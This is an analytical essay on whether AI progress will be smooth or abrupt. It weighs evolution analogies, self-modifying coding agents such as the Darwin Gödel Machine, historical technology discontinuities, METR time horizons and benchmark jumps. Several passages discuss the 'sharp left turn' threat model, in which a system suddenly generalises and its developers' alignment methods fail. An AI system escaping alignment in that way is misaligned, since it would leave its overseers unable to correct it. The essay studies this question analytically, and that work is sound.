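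Progress in these systems is often uneven. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports that the best scores often improved in sudden jumps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the best score so far changes only when a new program beats it, so its graph always rises in steps. A better test is to measure how much of the search contributes to the final result.

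*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) studied 121 runs of four evolutionary coding agents, with 100 rounds per run, and calls the dominant pattern "jackpot-then-flat". The best program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one, and most rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to it. About 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes a similar problem in AlphaEvolve, which can get stuck in loops where the score gradually rises by chance without real progress.

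On the mathematical tasks, Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of a run and tuned only their numerical constants. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the run's best score, so much of the later evolution achieved about as much as tuning the constants would have. A run like this can combine a few abrupt structural changes with many small numerical adjustments, so a forecaster who saw only the adjustments would have little warning of the next structural change.

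### Keeping designs that aren't the best

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that modifies its own code. The agent changes its tools and procedures, but its language model stays fixed. Over 80 rounds, its success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14% to 38% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. An archive keeps every agent that can still edit code, including mediocre ones, and any of them may become the parent of a new agent. The researchers compared this with stricter rules for choosing the parent.

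| Agent that gets modified next | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent in the archive, favouring high scores and few offspring | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest agent that can still edit code | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Of these rules, always choosing the best agent is the closest to selecting directly for the goal. It roughly doubled the starting scores, but keeping weaker agents available worked better. Always choosing the latest agent achieved almost nothing, but that rule hardly selects for performance, because a worse agent replaces a better one as long as it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, selecting too narrowly therefore lowered the score by about 10 percentage points, not the 27 lost by always choosing the latest agent.

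In the lineage that produced the best SWE-bench agent, two agents scored lower than their parents, at rounds 4 and 56, before a later one outscored all earlier agents. These dips resemble the harmful mutations in Avida, although some of the decline may be noise, since an agent that solves 40% of 60 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform, so it favours agents that lead to good ones even if they don't score well themselves. A monkey breeder could do the same only by keeping many lineages going for generations to see which ancestors produced good descendants.

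Selection's contribution to these systems is uncertain. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared an evolutionary system called ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem. One simpler method sampled many independent programs from a language model and kept the best, which matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other showed the model a random sample of earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck may have affected individual results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) found a clearer benefit from a more elaborate search. On the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, a plainer evolutionary method needed more than twice as many evaluations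 to do equally well.

The most abrupt improvement that Gideoni and colleagues describe came from changing the problem. In one case, search had reduced a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, where lower is better. After they reformulated the problem so that programs could explore a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. The earlier scores gave no sign of this, because the original formulation excluded the better solutions.

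Language models also take larger steps than evolution does. A model trained on text about similar problems can write several missing parts in a single edit, like turning on the last six switches at once. This can greatly shorten the time on a plateau, but the score still goes from 0 to 10 in one step.

### What the monkey breeder rewards

When Ngo asked about breeding monkeys for civilisation, Shah agreed that their progress would be much more continuous than ours, provided that the breeder could also reward signs of intelligence or culture along the way, on the assumption that a technological civilisation requires them. This is stepwise selection. In Avida, 23 of 50 runs succeeded with it and none succeeded without it.

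With the proviso, Shah's claim is much more plausible, but it depends on which signs the breeder rewards. Avida suggests that the list of rewarded signs can have gaps, as long as the rewarded abilities are real components of the final one. In the hard maze, the rewarded sign only looked like progress, and a breeder could make the same mistake. For example, rewarding monkeys for building the largest shelters might produce strong monkeys that stack branches and never teach each other anything. A better list would include imitation, teaching and language, but we know to include these because we have already seen one species succeed. Developers trying to build something that has never existed don't have such a list.

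The proviso also makes the breeder more like natural evolution. Evolution selected for memory, dexterity and social skill because they helped animals survive and reproduce, though it never selected for technology as such. These advantages may have worked like Avida's rewards for simpler functions, without anyone choosing them. If so, a breeder who selected only for technology could do worse than nature did.

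Even with a well-chosen list, the breeder's score may rise smoothly while the monkeys' power over their surroundings does not. Suppose a machine needs ten parts, and the breeder gives a group of monkeys a point for each part they can make. If each part is useful by itself, as a good axe is, the monkeys' power will grow along with the score, and Shah's prediction will probably be right. But if the parts are of little use separately, that power will hardly change until the machine is complete.

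## Do AI developers select for what evolution neglected?

Steady progress by monkeys bred for civilisation would support a forecast of steady AI progress only if AI developers are more like the breeder than like evolution. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo therefore also asked whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to their AI systems, and he gave this only a 30% chance. If they don't, an overhang could build up, and AI capabilities might jump when somebody tries a neglected improvement.

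### Improvements that researchers overlook

Whole fields have overlooked good ideas. Ngo's example is neural networks, which most AI researchers dismissed after *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book about the limits of simple networks. He also asked whether people who think AI researchers would easily do better than evolution would have predicted that cultural learning would greatly benefit chimpanzees, had they never seen an example of it. He suspected not. AI researchers do have humans as an example, but Ngo noted in 2020 that this had taught them little about how or why human intelligence works.

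A more recent oversight is easier to measure. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published rules for dividing a growing supply of computing power (compute) between a larger model and more training text. Two years later another team found that these rules gave too little to text. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that by 2023 the corrected rules reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3.7. The compute used for notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year, so developers who followed the old rules went about two years without a simple improvement equivalent to roughly eleven months of compute growth. It is unclear how many developers did so.

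Ngo's question is worded so that that one oversight makes the answer no. A 70% chance that developers will overlook something is therefore much less alarming than a 70% chance of a jump.

Ngo expected Christiano to reply that overlooked ideas rarely cause sharp changes in other technologies. He thought AI was different because people choose only the general structure of a modern AI system, and an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's numerical settings during training, determines most of the details. This gave him three reasons to doubt the comparison: growing compute might magnify an insight that arrives late, researchers don't understand what goes on inside their networks, and they may be unable to tell an optimiser what they want.

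The lack of understanding makes oversights more likely. Gundlach and colleagues tested several known improvements to language models one at a time. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the improvements would together reduce the compute needed by a factor of 21.7, but they actually reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Researchers who can't predict how known improvements will combine could easily miss an unknown one. It is less clear that poor understanding makes progress more abrupt. Shah objected that better understanding leads to more fundamental insights, which cause jumps, as with nuclear weapons. Researchers who work by trial and error might find mostly small improvements.

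### When an insight arrives late

An insight and compute are substitutes if the insight matters less when more compute is available, and complements if it matters more. Suppose a system's output equals its compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year. The table compares finding an insight at 10 units of compute with finding it at 1,000, and shows how long growth in compute alone would have taken to bring the same gain.

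| What the insight does | Found at 10 units | Found at 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 units | 10 to 15, or 3.4 months | 1,000 to 1,005, or about a day |
| Triples output | 10 to 30, or 9 months | 1,000 to 3,000, or 9 months |
| Triples output at 10 units but multiplies it by 30 at 1,000 | 10 to 30, or 9 months | 1,000 to 30,000, or 2.4 years |

An insight that adds 5 units of output hardly matters once compute has raised output to 1,000. One that triples output adds 20 units if it comes early, when output is 10, and 2,000 if it comes late, when output is 1,000. This is why Ngo worried that growing compute could turn a late insight into a much bigger jump. But AI Impacts measures discontinuities in years of progress, and on that measure the tripling is the same size whenever it comes, so delay makes the jump bigger only if the multiplier grows with compute.

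Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important recent insight was of this kind. They compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. They estimate the ratio at about 77 at the scale of 2017, when the transformer appeared, and 352 for an early style of transformer at the scale of 2023.

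At 4.1-fold growth a year, a factor of 77 equals about three years of growth and a factor of 352 about four. So if everyone had overlooked the transformer until 2023, the jump would have been roughly a year larger. Either jump would be small by AI Impacts' standards. The calculation is rough because the two factors compare slightly different transformers and both are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million adjustable settings. It also measures compute saved, not the usefulness of the resulting models, which could have risen more abruptly.

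Growing compute also makes such an insight harder to miss. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* imagines a 2026 in which nobody had discovered the transformer. Even a badly built transformer might then beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one. Somebody still has to try the idea, but the longer researchers overlook it, the less skill they need to recognise it once they do.

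Ngo guessed that insight and compute used to be substitutes because programmers wrote expert knowledge into their systems, but became complements as researchers turned to general methods that exploit more compute. Later estimates mostly support him. According to Forethought's account of the Gundlach results, language models became about 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025, but would have become only 155 times more efficient at a fixed, fairly small amount of compute. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes credits other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 with perhaps a tenfold gain, though he relies heavily on the same research. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates of this progress by almost a factor of ten, and that most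 of the progress may come from better training data.

Ngo also thought that technology in general was a slightly misleading comparison, because AI depends so directly on compute. He would prefer to look at fields in which an essential resource was getting exponentially cheaper, such as those that rely on DNA sequencing. This is a fair criticism of Christiano's base rate, but Ngo didn't say how often progress in such fields had jumped.

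### Clever selectors and steady targets

The second question hardly mattered to Shah, who cared about what was being selected for, not how clever the selector was. To persuade him, Ngo would have to show that developers are not selecting for intelligence. Ngo replied that people are clever enough to find big improvements but may spend long periods looking in the wrong direction.

Some of Ngo's own examples support Shah's emphasis on the target. Ngo looked for more cases in which evolution had missed an important leap, and considered invasive species and runaway sexual selection. He decided that both were better described as changes in what selection favoured than as a species quickly becoming much fitter in the same environment.

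But a steady target doesn't guarantee steady progress. Lenski's rule for choosing bacteria never changed, yet the bacteria in one flask improved suddenly. Selecting for usefulness can also be short-sighted. Neural networks were not very useful on the computers of the 1970s, so researchers who judged systems only by their immediate usefulness would have neglected them too. Shah's argument works best for abilities that customers value even in a crude form.

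### What developers can measure

Developers can't select for usefulness directly, because an optimiser needs a score that a computer can calculate an enormous number of times. They choose a measurable proxy instead. Ngo thought developers might build AGI by training on whatever tasks are easiest to measure and seem to require intelligence, and hoping the skills carry over to other work. He gave the example of GPT-3, which was trained to predict the next piece of text.

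Developers in 2025 and 2026 still begin with prediction. They then train models on how people judge the models' answers, and on problems a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with known solutions and programs that must pass tests. Forethought thinks this last method, which rewards a model for reasoning its way to a correct answer, has probably caused the largest single leap in AI performance of the last few years.

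It is harder to say how far the gains carry over to other tasks. Forethought suspects that the method matters mainly because it improves performance on tasks unlike those in training, but knows of no clear public way to measure that. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes wrote that OpenAI's o1, an early model of this kind, had improved on new problems in science and mathematics. He had also heard that such models became slightly worse at poetry, but wasn't sure how to interpret that. This is good evidence that the gains transfer between similar tasks, but very weak evidence about whether they transfer further.

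Pope, in a reply to critics, explained why a proxy for quality can stop working. A model produces many answers, something scores them, and developers train the next model on the highest-scoring ones. Repeating this helps as long as a higher score means a better answer. In chess it always does, because the rules determine who won. But nobody has a quick and reliable way to tell which of two scientific theories or military strategies is better. Pope expects that in most fields the scores will eventually stop matching quality, and further rounds will then stop helping.

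Developers also use small experiments as proxies when deciding what to do in large training runs. Forethought cites research in which filtering out low-quality training text helped when compute was scarce but did harm when there was enough of it. A developer who relied on small experiments would keep the filter and might reject ideas that only help at a larger scale.

The gap between proxy and usefulness can create an overhang like the one Christiano describes in apes. Suppose developers score models only on tasks that take an hour. A model might have most of what it needs to manage a month-long project but lack the habit of keeping good notes, which the tests never reward. If developers then started training for month-long projects, performance on them could rise very quickly. Christiano claimed that this hadn't yet mattered for the field as a whole. Ngo found that plausible but expected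 it to become a bigger problem as AI systems generalise in ways people understand less well.

Customers make it less likely that developers will neglect a useful ability for long. A company that wants month-long projects done will notice when a model can't do them, and will pay for one that can. This argument is weaker for abilities that nobody knows how to ask for.

People can also fill the gaps in an AI system's abilities, which Ngo gives as a reason to expect its economic value to rise fairly continuously. An animal has to be good at everything its survival requires, but an AI system can be valuable while people do the parts of a job that it can't. However, its value may jump when the last gap closes. Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which takes a person an hour and an AI system a minute. With five steps automated, the job takes about five hours instead of ten. With nine, it takes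 69 minutes, and with all ten it takes 10 minutes. Automating the last step makes the job almost seven times faster, a larger speedup than automating any earlier step.

### Two searches, one inside the other

"Selection" in AI can mean researchers choosing between methods or an optimiser adjusting a network. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) distinguishes an outer algorithm, which searches, from the inner algorithm it finds. When developers train a system to play Pac-Man, the outer algorithm is the learning procedure and the inner one is the player it produces. In human history, evolution was the outer algorithm and the brain's way of working was the inner one. These parallels can make training an AI seem to correspond to evolution.

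Byrnes thinks this is the wrong comparison, because the brain is a learning algorithm and people write AI learning algorithms themselves. He prefers to compare the human genome to a program's source code, a person's lifetime of learning to a training run, an adult to a trained model, and evolution to the engineers who write the code.

He argues that automated search works best for algorithms that need little computing power to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks but work by fairly simple principles. If every candidate took months to test, an automated search would yield too little information to design a good one from scratch, and impatient programmers would inspect the results and improve the algorithm by hand.

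Byrnes said the weakest part of his argument was the possibility that training could produce a model that already knows a lot and can extend its knowledge without limit, with no further help from the outer algorithm. Evolution would then be a better comparison for training. In 2021 he thought GPT-3 could work out some things for itself, but not without limit.

A jump in AI would look different depending on whether evolution corresponds to engineers or to training. In the first case, the human jump raises the question of whether researchers will overlook something, as Ngo asked. In the second, the question is whether abilities will appear suddenly within a training run. Even on Byrnes's preferred match, a single run can take a system from novice to expert in days, so the results of steady research may not look steady from outside.

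### The learning that evolution threw away

Pope argues that the overhang behind the human jump was the learning that died with each generation until culture began to preserve it. Its size depends on how many more updates a brain makes than evolution does in the same time. He conservatively assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes only one in that time. If people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, he estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

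Pope sees no comparable waste in AI. Developers spend most of their compute on training one large model, which keeps what it learns. They start from scratch with the next model, but this wastes little compute because each new model uses far more than the last. If every model used ten times as much compute as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest. Even reusing their training perfectly would therefore bring only a modest gain.

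He adds that developers have tried putting one learning process inside another. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much compute in the inner process, but later researchers removed almost all of that inner computation and got about the same performance. Pope concludes that the human jump is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system suddenly becomes much more general and its developers' methods for aligning it with their intentions fail. He doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because AI systems might speed up AI research or gather their own training data much faster than people can.

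Some critics doubt that Pope has identified the cause of the human jump. Many animals learn from their parents, so if passing on learning were enough, other species should have made a similar jump. A defender can answer that what other animals pass on doesn't keep improving. But the critics illustrate another possible kind of cause with a deliberately silly example, in which any ancestor who repeated one exact string of 128 binary digits could cast a spell that raised its fitness by 50%. Our ancestors might have been able to learn the string long before any of them happened on it. A jump with a cause like that would be much harder to rule out for AI, because a system can have plenty of memory and still lack the crucial idea.

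Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, objected to the word "no" in Pope's title. He argued that if human civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, people would surely have taken that as evidence about AI, so the jump that did occur must also be evidence. Pope replied that his explanation made a human jump nearly certain, whether or not optimising processes generally tend to jump.

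They can both be nearly right, by the same arithmetic as for Christiano's explanation. Suppose someone gives such a general tendency a 20% chance of existing and thinks it would have made a human jump certain. If Pope's mechanism alone made a jump 95% likely, observing a jump raises the 20% only to about 21%, although observing no jump would have lowered it to zero. If the mechanism made a jump only 50% likely, the 20% rises to 33%. The size of the update depends on how well we understand what happened to our ancestors, which is what the biological critics dispute.

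### Systems that learn or do research themselves

Mowshowitz also thought that Pope's two routes to a fast takeoff closely resemble human culture. He compared AI systems that improve AI training to people working out how to teach others, and systems that look for new data to people creating better lessons for their children. Pope considers the resemblance low for the first route and moderate for the second. He doesn't expect either to start a process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it, as culture did.

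Mowshowitz asked why not, since an AI that matched a human researcher could run faster and in many copies. He accepted that AI would probably take over some research tasks before others, but thought the whole change might take only a few years. His argument is about speed, and if AI takes over research one task at a time, each stage still gives some warning of the next, at least until people are doing only the last few tasks.

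In his 2025 review, Byrnes argued that Pope had explained only part of what culture does. Knowledge grows when people produce and share ideas, select the good ones, and build on them. Language models already absorb and share ideas very well, but Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that the public models of the time couldn't build up knowledge by selecting ideas. A scientist who recognises a mistake stops believing it, and later textbooks leave it out, whereas a model might recognise a mistake during a conversation without any change to its permanent knowledge.

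His example of the full process is a group of mathematicians who are locked in a building for a month with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, could also keep improving without human examples, because the rules determined exactly who won each game. Proof-checking software can similarly determine whether a proof is correct. But people developed mathematics without such software, using a sense of which ideas were plausible, and that sense improved with practice. They also apply it to law, business and military strategy, where no perfect check exists.

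AlphaEvolve partly fits this description, since it builds on its own earlier successes, but it relies on a separate evaluator to judge them. Pope thinks this kind of learning works only while a system is better at judging answers than at producing them, and that in most fields this advantage eventually runs out. Byrnes thinks a system's judgement can keep improving along with its work, as it does in people. Rapid AI progress in mathematics and programming doesn't settle their disagreement, because computers can check the answers in those fields. A better test would be whether a system could keep improving for a long time at something like legal strategy without people correcting it.

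Even if Byrnes is right, the ability might not arrive abruptly. Another researcher told him that developers already had crude ways for models to learn from their own reasoning, and saw no special reason to expect a jump in this area. Byrnes himself guesses that the change will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. A commenter on the same review was optimistic that capabilities would grow fairly smoothly, giving developers experience with each generation of models, but made an exception for AI systems that improve themselves. Byrnes paraphrased this, uncharitably by his own account, as the claim that a sharp left turn will never happen because it hasn't happened yet.

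In place of the comparison with evolution, Byrnes also imagines a designer called Ev who builds humans 100,000 years ago, leaves them alone, and returns today to find cities, contraceptives and video games. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses this story to reconcile Byrnes with Pope, by treating Ev's absence as the slack in the process. AI developers may not be wasting billions of lifetimes of learning, but they could still leave a learning system without close supervision. Ev is surprised partly because she stayed away so long, and she would have seen much smaller changes if she had visited every century. Developers can check far more often, though a system that worked a thousand times faster than people would do a century's work in about five weeks.

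### Which differences affect abruptness?

Anson Ho, who reviewed many of these comparisons, added a third level to Byrnes's two, so that a comparison can concern the outer search, the inner algorithm it finds, or the effects on the world. Ho was unsure how useful the scheme was, but it helps separate differences that are relevant to abruptness from those that aren't. The judgements in the last column of the table are based on the arguments above and are not Ho's.

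| Level | Difference between evolution and AI | Effect on abruptness |
|---|---|---|
| Outer search | Developers want useful systems throughout, but select through proxies | Makes an overhang less likely, except in abilities the proxies miss |
| Outer search | Compute grows rapidly while researchers look for insights | Enlarges a late jump if the insight works better at larger scale |
| Inner algorithm | A trained model keeps what it learned, while most animal learning dies with the animal | Removes the particular overhang that Pope describes |
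| Inner algorithm | AI systems learned language early, while our ancestors acquired it late | Makes a jump that depended on language coming last unlikely to recur |
| Inner algorithm | The brain runs on about 20 watts, while AI training uses far more energy | Little |
| Effects | People can do the parts of a job that AI can't | Smooths early gains but may leave a large one for the end |
| Effects | Developers can copy a trained system | Spreads each gain faster, whether or not progress is smooth |

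Ho had very little confidence that the order of learning was an important difference, but it may matter more for abruptness than for the other questions Ho considered. Ngo suggested, as one explanation for why apes lack culture, that they needed other skills before language could develop. If the human jump came from adding language to an animal that already had everything else, AI developers have added these abilities in a different order. Some other late addition, such as the ability Byrnes describes to keep learning, could still cause a similar jump.

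Progress can also look abrupt for one technology but gradual for the field as a whole. Ho's example is the light-emitting diode, which appeared around 1960 and improved drastically in the 1990s. The improvement looks like a jump on a graph of LED efficiency alone, but it continues a fairly smooth curve on a graph of the best efficiency of any light source, because other kinds of lamp had already been improving. Similarly, a new kind of AI system could improve very suddenly without causing a jump in overall AI capabilities, provided that older systems were already doing much of the same work.

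## Has AI progress so far borne out either forecast?

If selecting for usefulness makes progress smooth, people should have found AI worth paying for while it was still weak, better versions should have followed in small steps, and broad measures of capability should have stayed close to their earlier trends. If the landscape has a jump, there could instead be few useful precursors and one late step that brings most of the gain. But progress before that step can also look smooth, so the two forecasts overlap for most of the period we can observe.

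In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful in each field until its output matched that of people. He thought its impact would then take about a year to double, rather than weeks. He predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants". OpenAI had just released Codex, a model that writes programs, and he guessed that its income would quickly reach a little under ten million dollars a year and then double annually.

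Yudkowsky said he should not be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved greatly within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He expected regulation to keep even very clever AI out of most of the economy, so world output would stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. He made more confident claims about what happens after AI far exceeds human abilities.

They also disagreed about where jumps come from. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that broke the earlier trend in computer Go. Christiano replied that a large laboratory had entered a field of individual programmers, that the jump was still only a few years' worth of progress, and that such jumps would become rarer as investment grew. Yudkowsky answered that the decisive system might be a strange prototype at the edge of the field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane was at the edge of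 transport research. So far the best-performing systems have come from the best-funded companies, which fits Christiano's picture, but Yudkowsky had said this could happen too.

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's model predicted crazy things at the end and nothing crazy beforehand. Such a forecast is hard to refute, and smooth progress is only slight evidence against it. In 2021 Christiano gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff, in which world output doubles in one year without first doubling over four years. He gave 10% to 20% to the more extreme kind of world Yudkowsky imagined. Suppose smooth progress so far had a 90% chance if takeoff will be slow and a 60% chance if it will be fast. Observing it would then lower Christiano's 30% only to about 22%.

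### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one test that would resolve soon. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records their probabilities that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025. Christiano gave less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems, under the same time limits as the human contestants and without tools (Willison 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*).

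The terms left some room for argument. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano, in comments on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, said he had meant an AI built before the contest. Yudkowsky had given the result about twice the probability Christiano had, so if it counts, it should about double his weight relative to Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's relative weight would have risen by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

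Christiano later added that neither of them had thought about the question carefully, and that it would be reasonable not to update much. The bet is also better evidence about when AI reaches a given capability than about whether progress comes in jumps, since an AI can reach gold early through smooth progress that is faster than expected. Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which is a change in his expected timing.

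### How often do technologies jump?

Christiano's default relies on jumps being rare in other technologies. AI Impacts knew of about five when it compiled its catalogue of arguments, but found many more in its larger historical study. The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to book production. In 20 of the trends, they found a total of 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, which they traced to 63 events. Ten of those events were clearly more than a century ahead of an established trend. One was the nuclear bomb, which was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive.

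Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. Large, clear jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year but accounted for about 14% of all progress. The first figure is low partly because it includes long periods when little happened. It is a rough starting point for estimating whether AI will jump next year, but the 14% is a better guide to whether the remaining progress towards very powerful AI will include a jump.

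The study also gives some evidence on Christiano's claim that jumps mostly affect things nobody is mainly trying to improve. AI Impacts separated measures of performance from features, which are good to have but are not the point of the activity.

| What the trend measures | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features, such as the size of ships | 16 | 13 | 11 |
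| Technical features, such as the brightness of lights | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance, such as cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Everything else | 8 | 1 | 1 |

If large jumps were equally likely in product features and product performance, the chance that all eleven would fall among the features would be about 0.6%. That figure overstates the evidence, because several of the features are different ways of measuring the same tall buildings. AI Impacts also left out two apparent jumps in cotton cleaning because the 18th-century data were so poor, and counting them would raise the figure to about 4%. Still, Christiano would predict this pattern. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. The German army gave up accuracy and payload to achieve this, apparently because it wanted to frighten Parisians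 more than to destroy particular targets.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is a harder case for him. It was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner, although people had long wanted to cross the ocean quickly. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed made no difference to the record until their range, which was also growing steadily, reached about 1,600 miles. AI could jump in the same way if systems became fast and cheap long before they were reliable enough to finish a large project. Such jumps may be predictable. Grace notes that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have forecast the similar jump that intercontinental missiles caused in 1957.

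AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its finding that 32% had a large, clear one is a rough upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Twelve, or 24%, seemed to have had a big discontinuity, and its guess that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests gives 8%. It then raises the figure to 30% for AI, admittedly without a principled method. The judgements about individual technologies came mostly from reading their Wikipedia entries. One reader objected that anything looks continuous with enough hindsight, and asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the Aztecs' perspective.

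These base rates are also hard to apply to AI, because a jump years ahead of the trend is almost impossible in a field that moves this fast. If a measure doubles every seven months, it would have to grow about 140,000-fold at once to be ten years ahead of its trend. Another commenter on the same post calculated that a secret project spending ten thousand times as much as the largest AI projects of the day would be slightly less than four years ahead. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in either of its AI trends, chess and image recognition, but a much smaller jump could change the world.

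### The length of tasks AI can finish

Perhaps the best-known record of recent AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. According to METR (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

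Progress has been faster lately. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast from January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24, with a 20% chance of more than 40. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models had reached about a work week by November, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, which *METR Time Horizons* had already argued for after an earlier update.

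Going from five hours to forty is three doublings, which would have taken 21 months at the old rate but took about a year. By AI Impacts' measure, this is a discontinuity of roughly nine months. The rate of growth has changed much more than the level, and Christiano expected growth to accelerate. So the curve, to the extent it can be trusted, looks broadly like his forecast.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The check could not rule out that stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time. The measurements are weakest for the long tasks, which matter most to this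 dispute. Of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in METR's January set, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The results may also transfer poorly to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's observed horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, so the gap widened. If the gap had stayed at a factor of 33, real work would have lagged the benchmark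 by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace, but progress would have been just as smooth.

### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

Progress in the same year looks far more abrupt on other measures. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. AI moved quickly through the human range on this test, whereas Christiano had predicted in 2021 that it would do so slowly on many tasks.

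Steady improvement can produce scores like these. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model fails if it gets any of them wrong, and its error rate per step halves every two months.

| Month | Chance of an error at each step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 20% | 11% |
| 4 | 10% | 35% |
| 6 | 5% | 60% |
| 8 | 2.5% | 78% |

The middle column changes gradually, but someone who tested the model only at the beginning and the end would see it go from hopeless to good. ARC-AGI-3 scores may have risen for this reason. Developers may also have begun training for this kind of puzzle once the test existed, a small version of Christiano's story about apes, or the models may have crossed a real threshold in reasoning. The scores alone are consistent with all three explanations. New benchmarks are also a biased sample, because their designers choose tasks that current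 models fail, so scores start near zero and can only rise.

Scores also depend on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. Someone who had seen only the first score could have mistaken the missing 30 points for a limit of the model.

For a customer who needs all ten steps, the score matters more than the smooth error rate, which is useful mainly as a warning, so the score should not be dismissed as an artefact. Readers had the same argument about GPT-3 in the comments on *A prior for technological discontinuities*. One called GPT-3 an almost central example of continuous progress, because its ability to predict text followed a known scaling law. Another replied that a model could be on trend at predicting text and still be a discontinuity in reasoning or writing code, and that a jump in any strategically important ability would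 matter.

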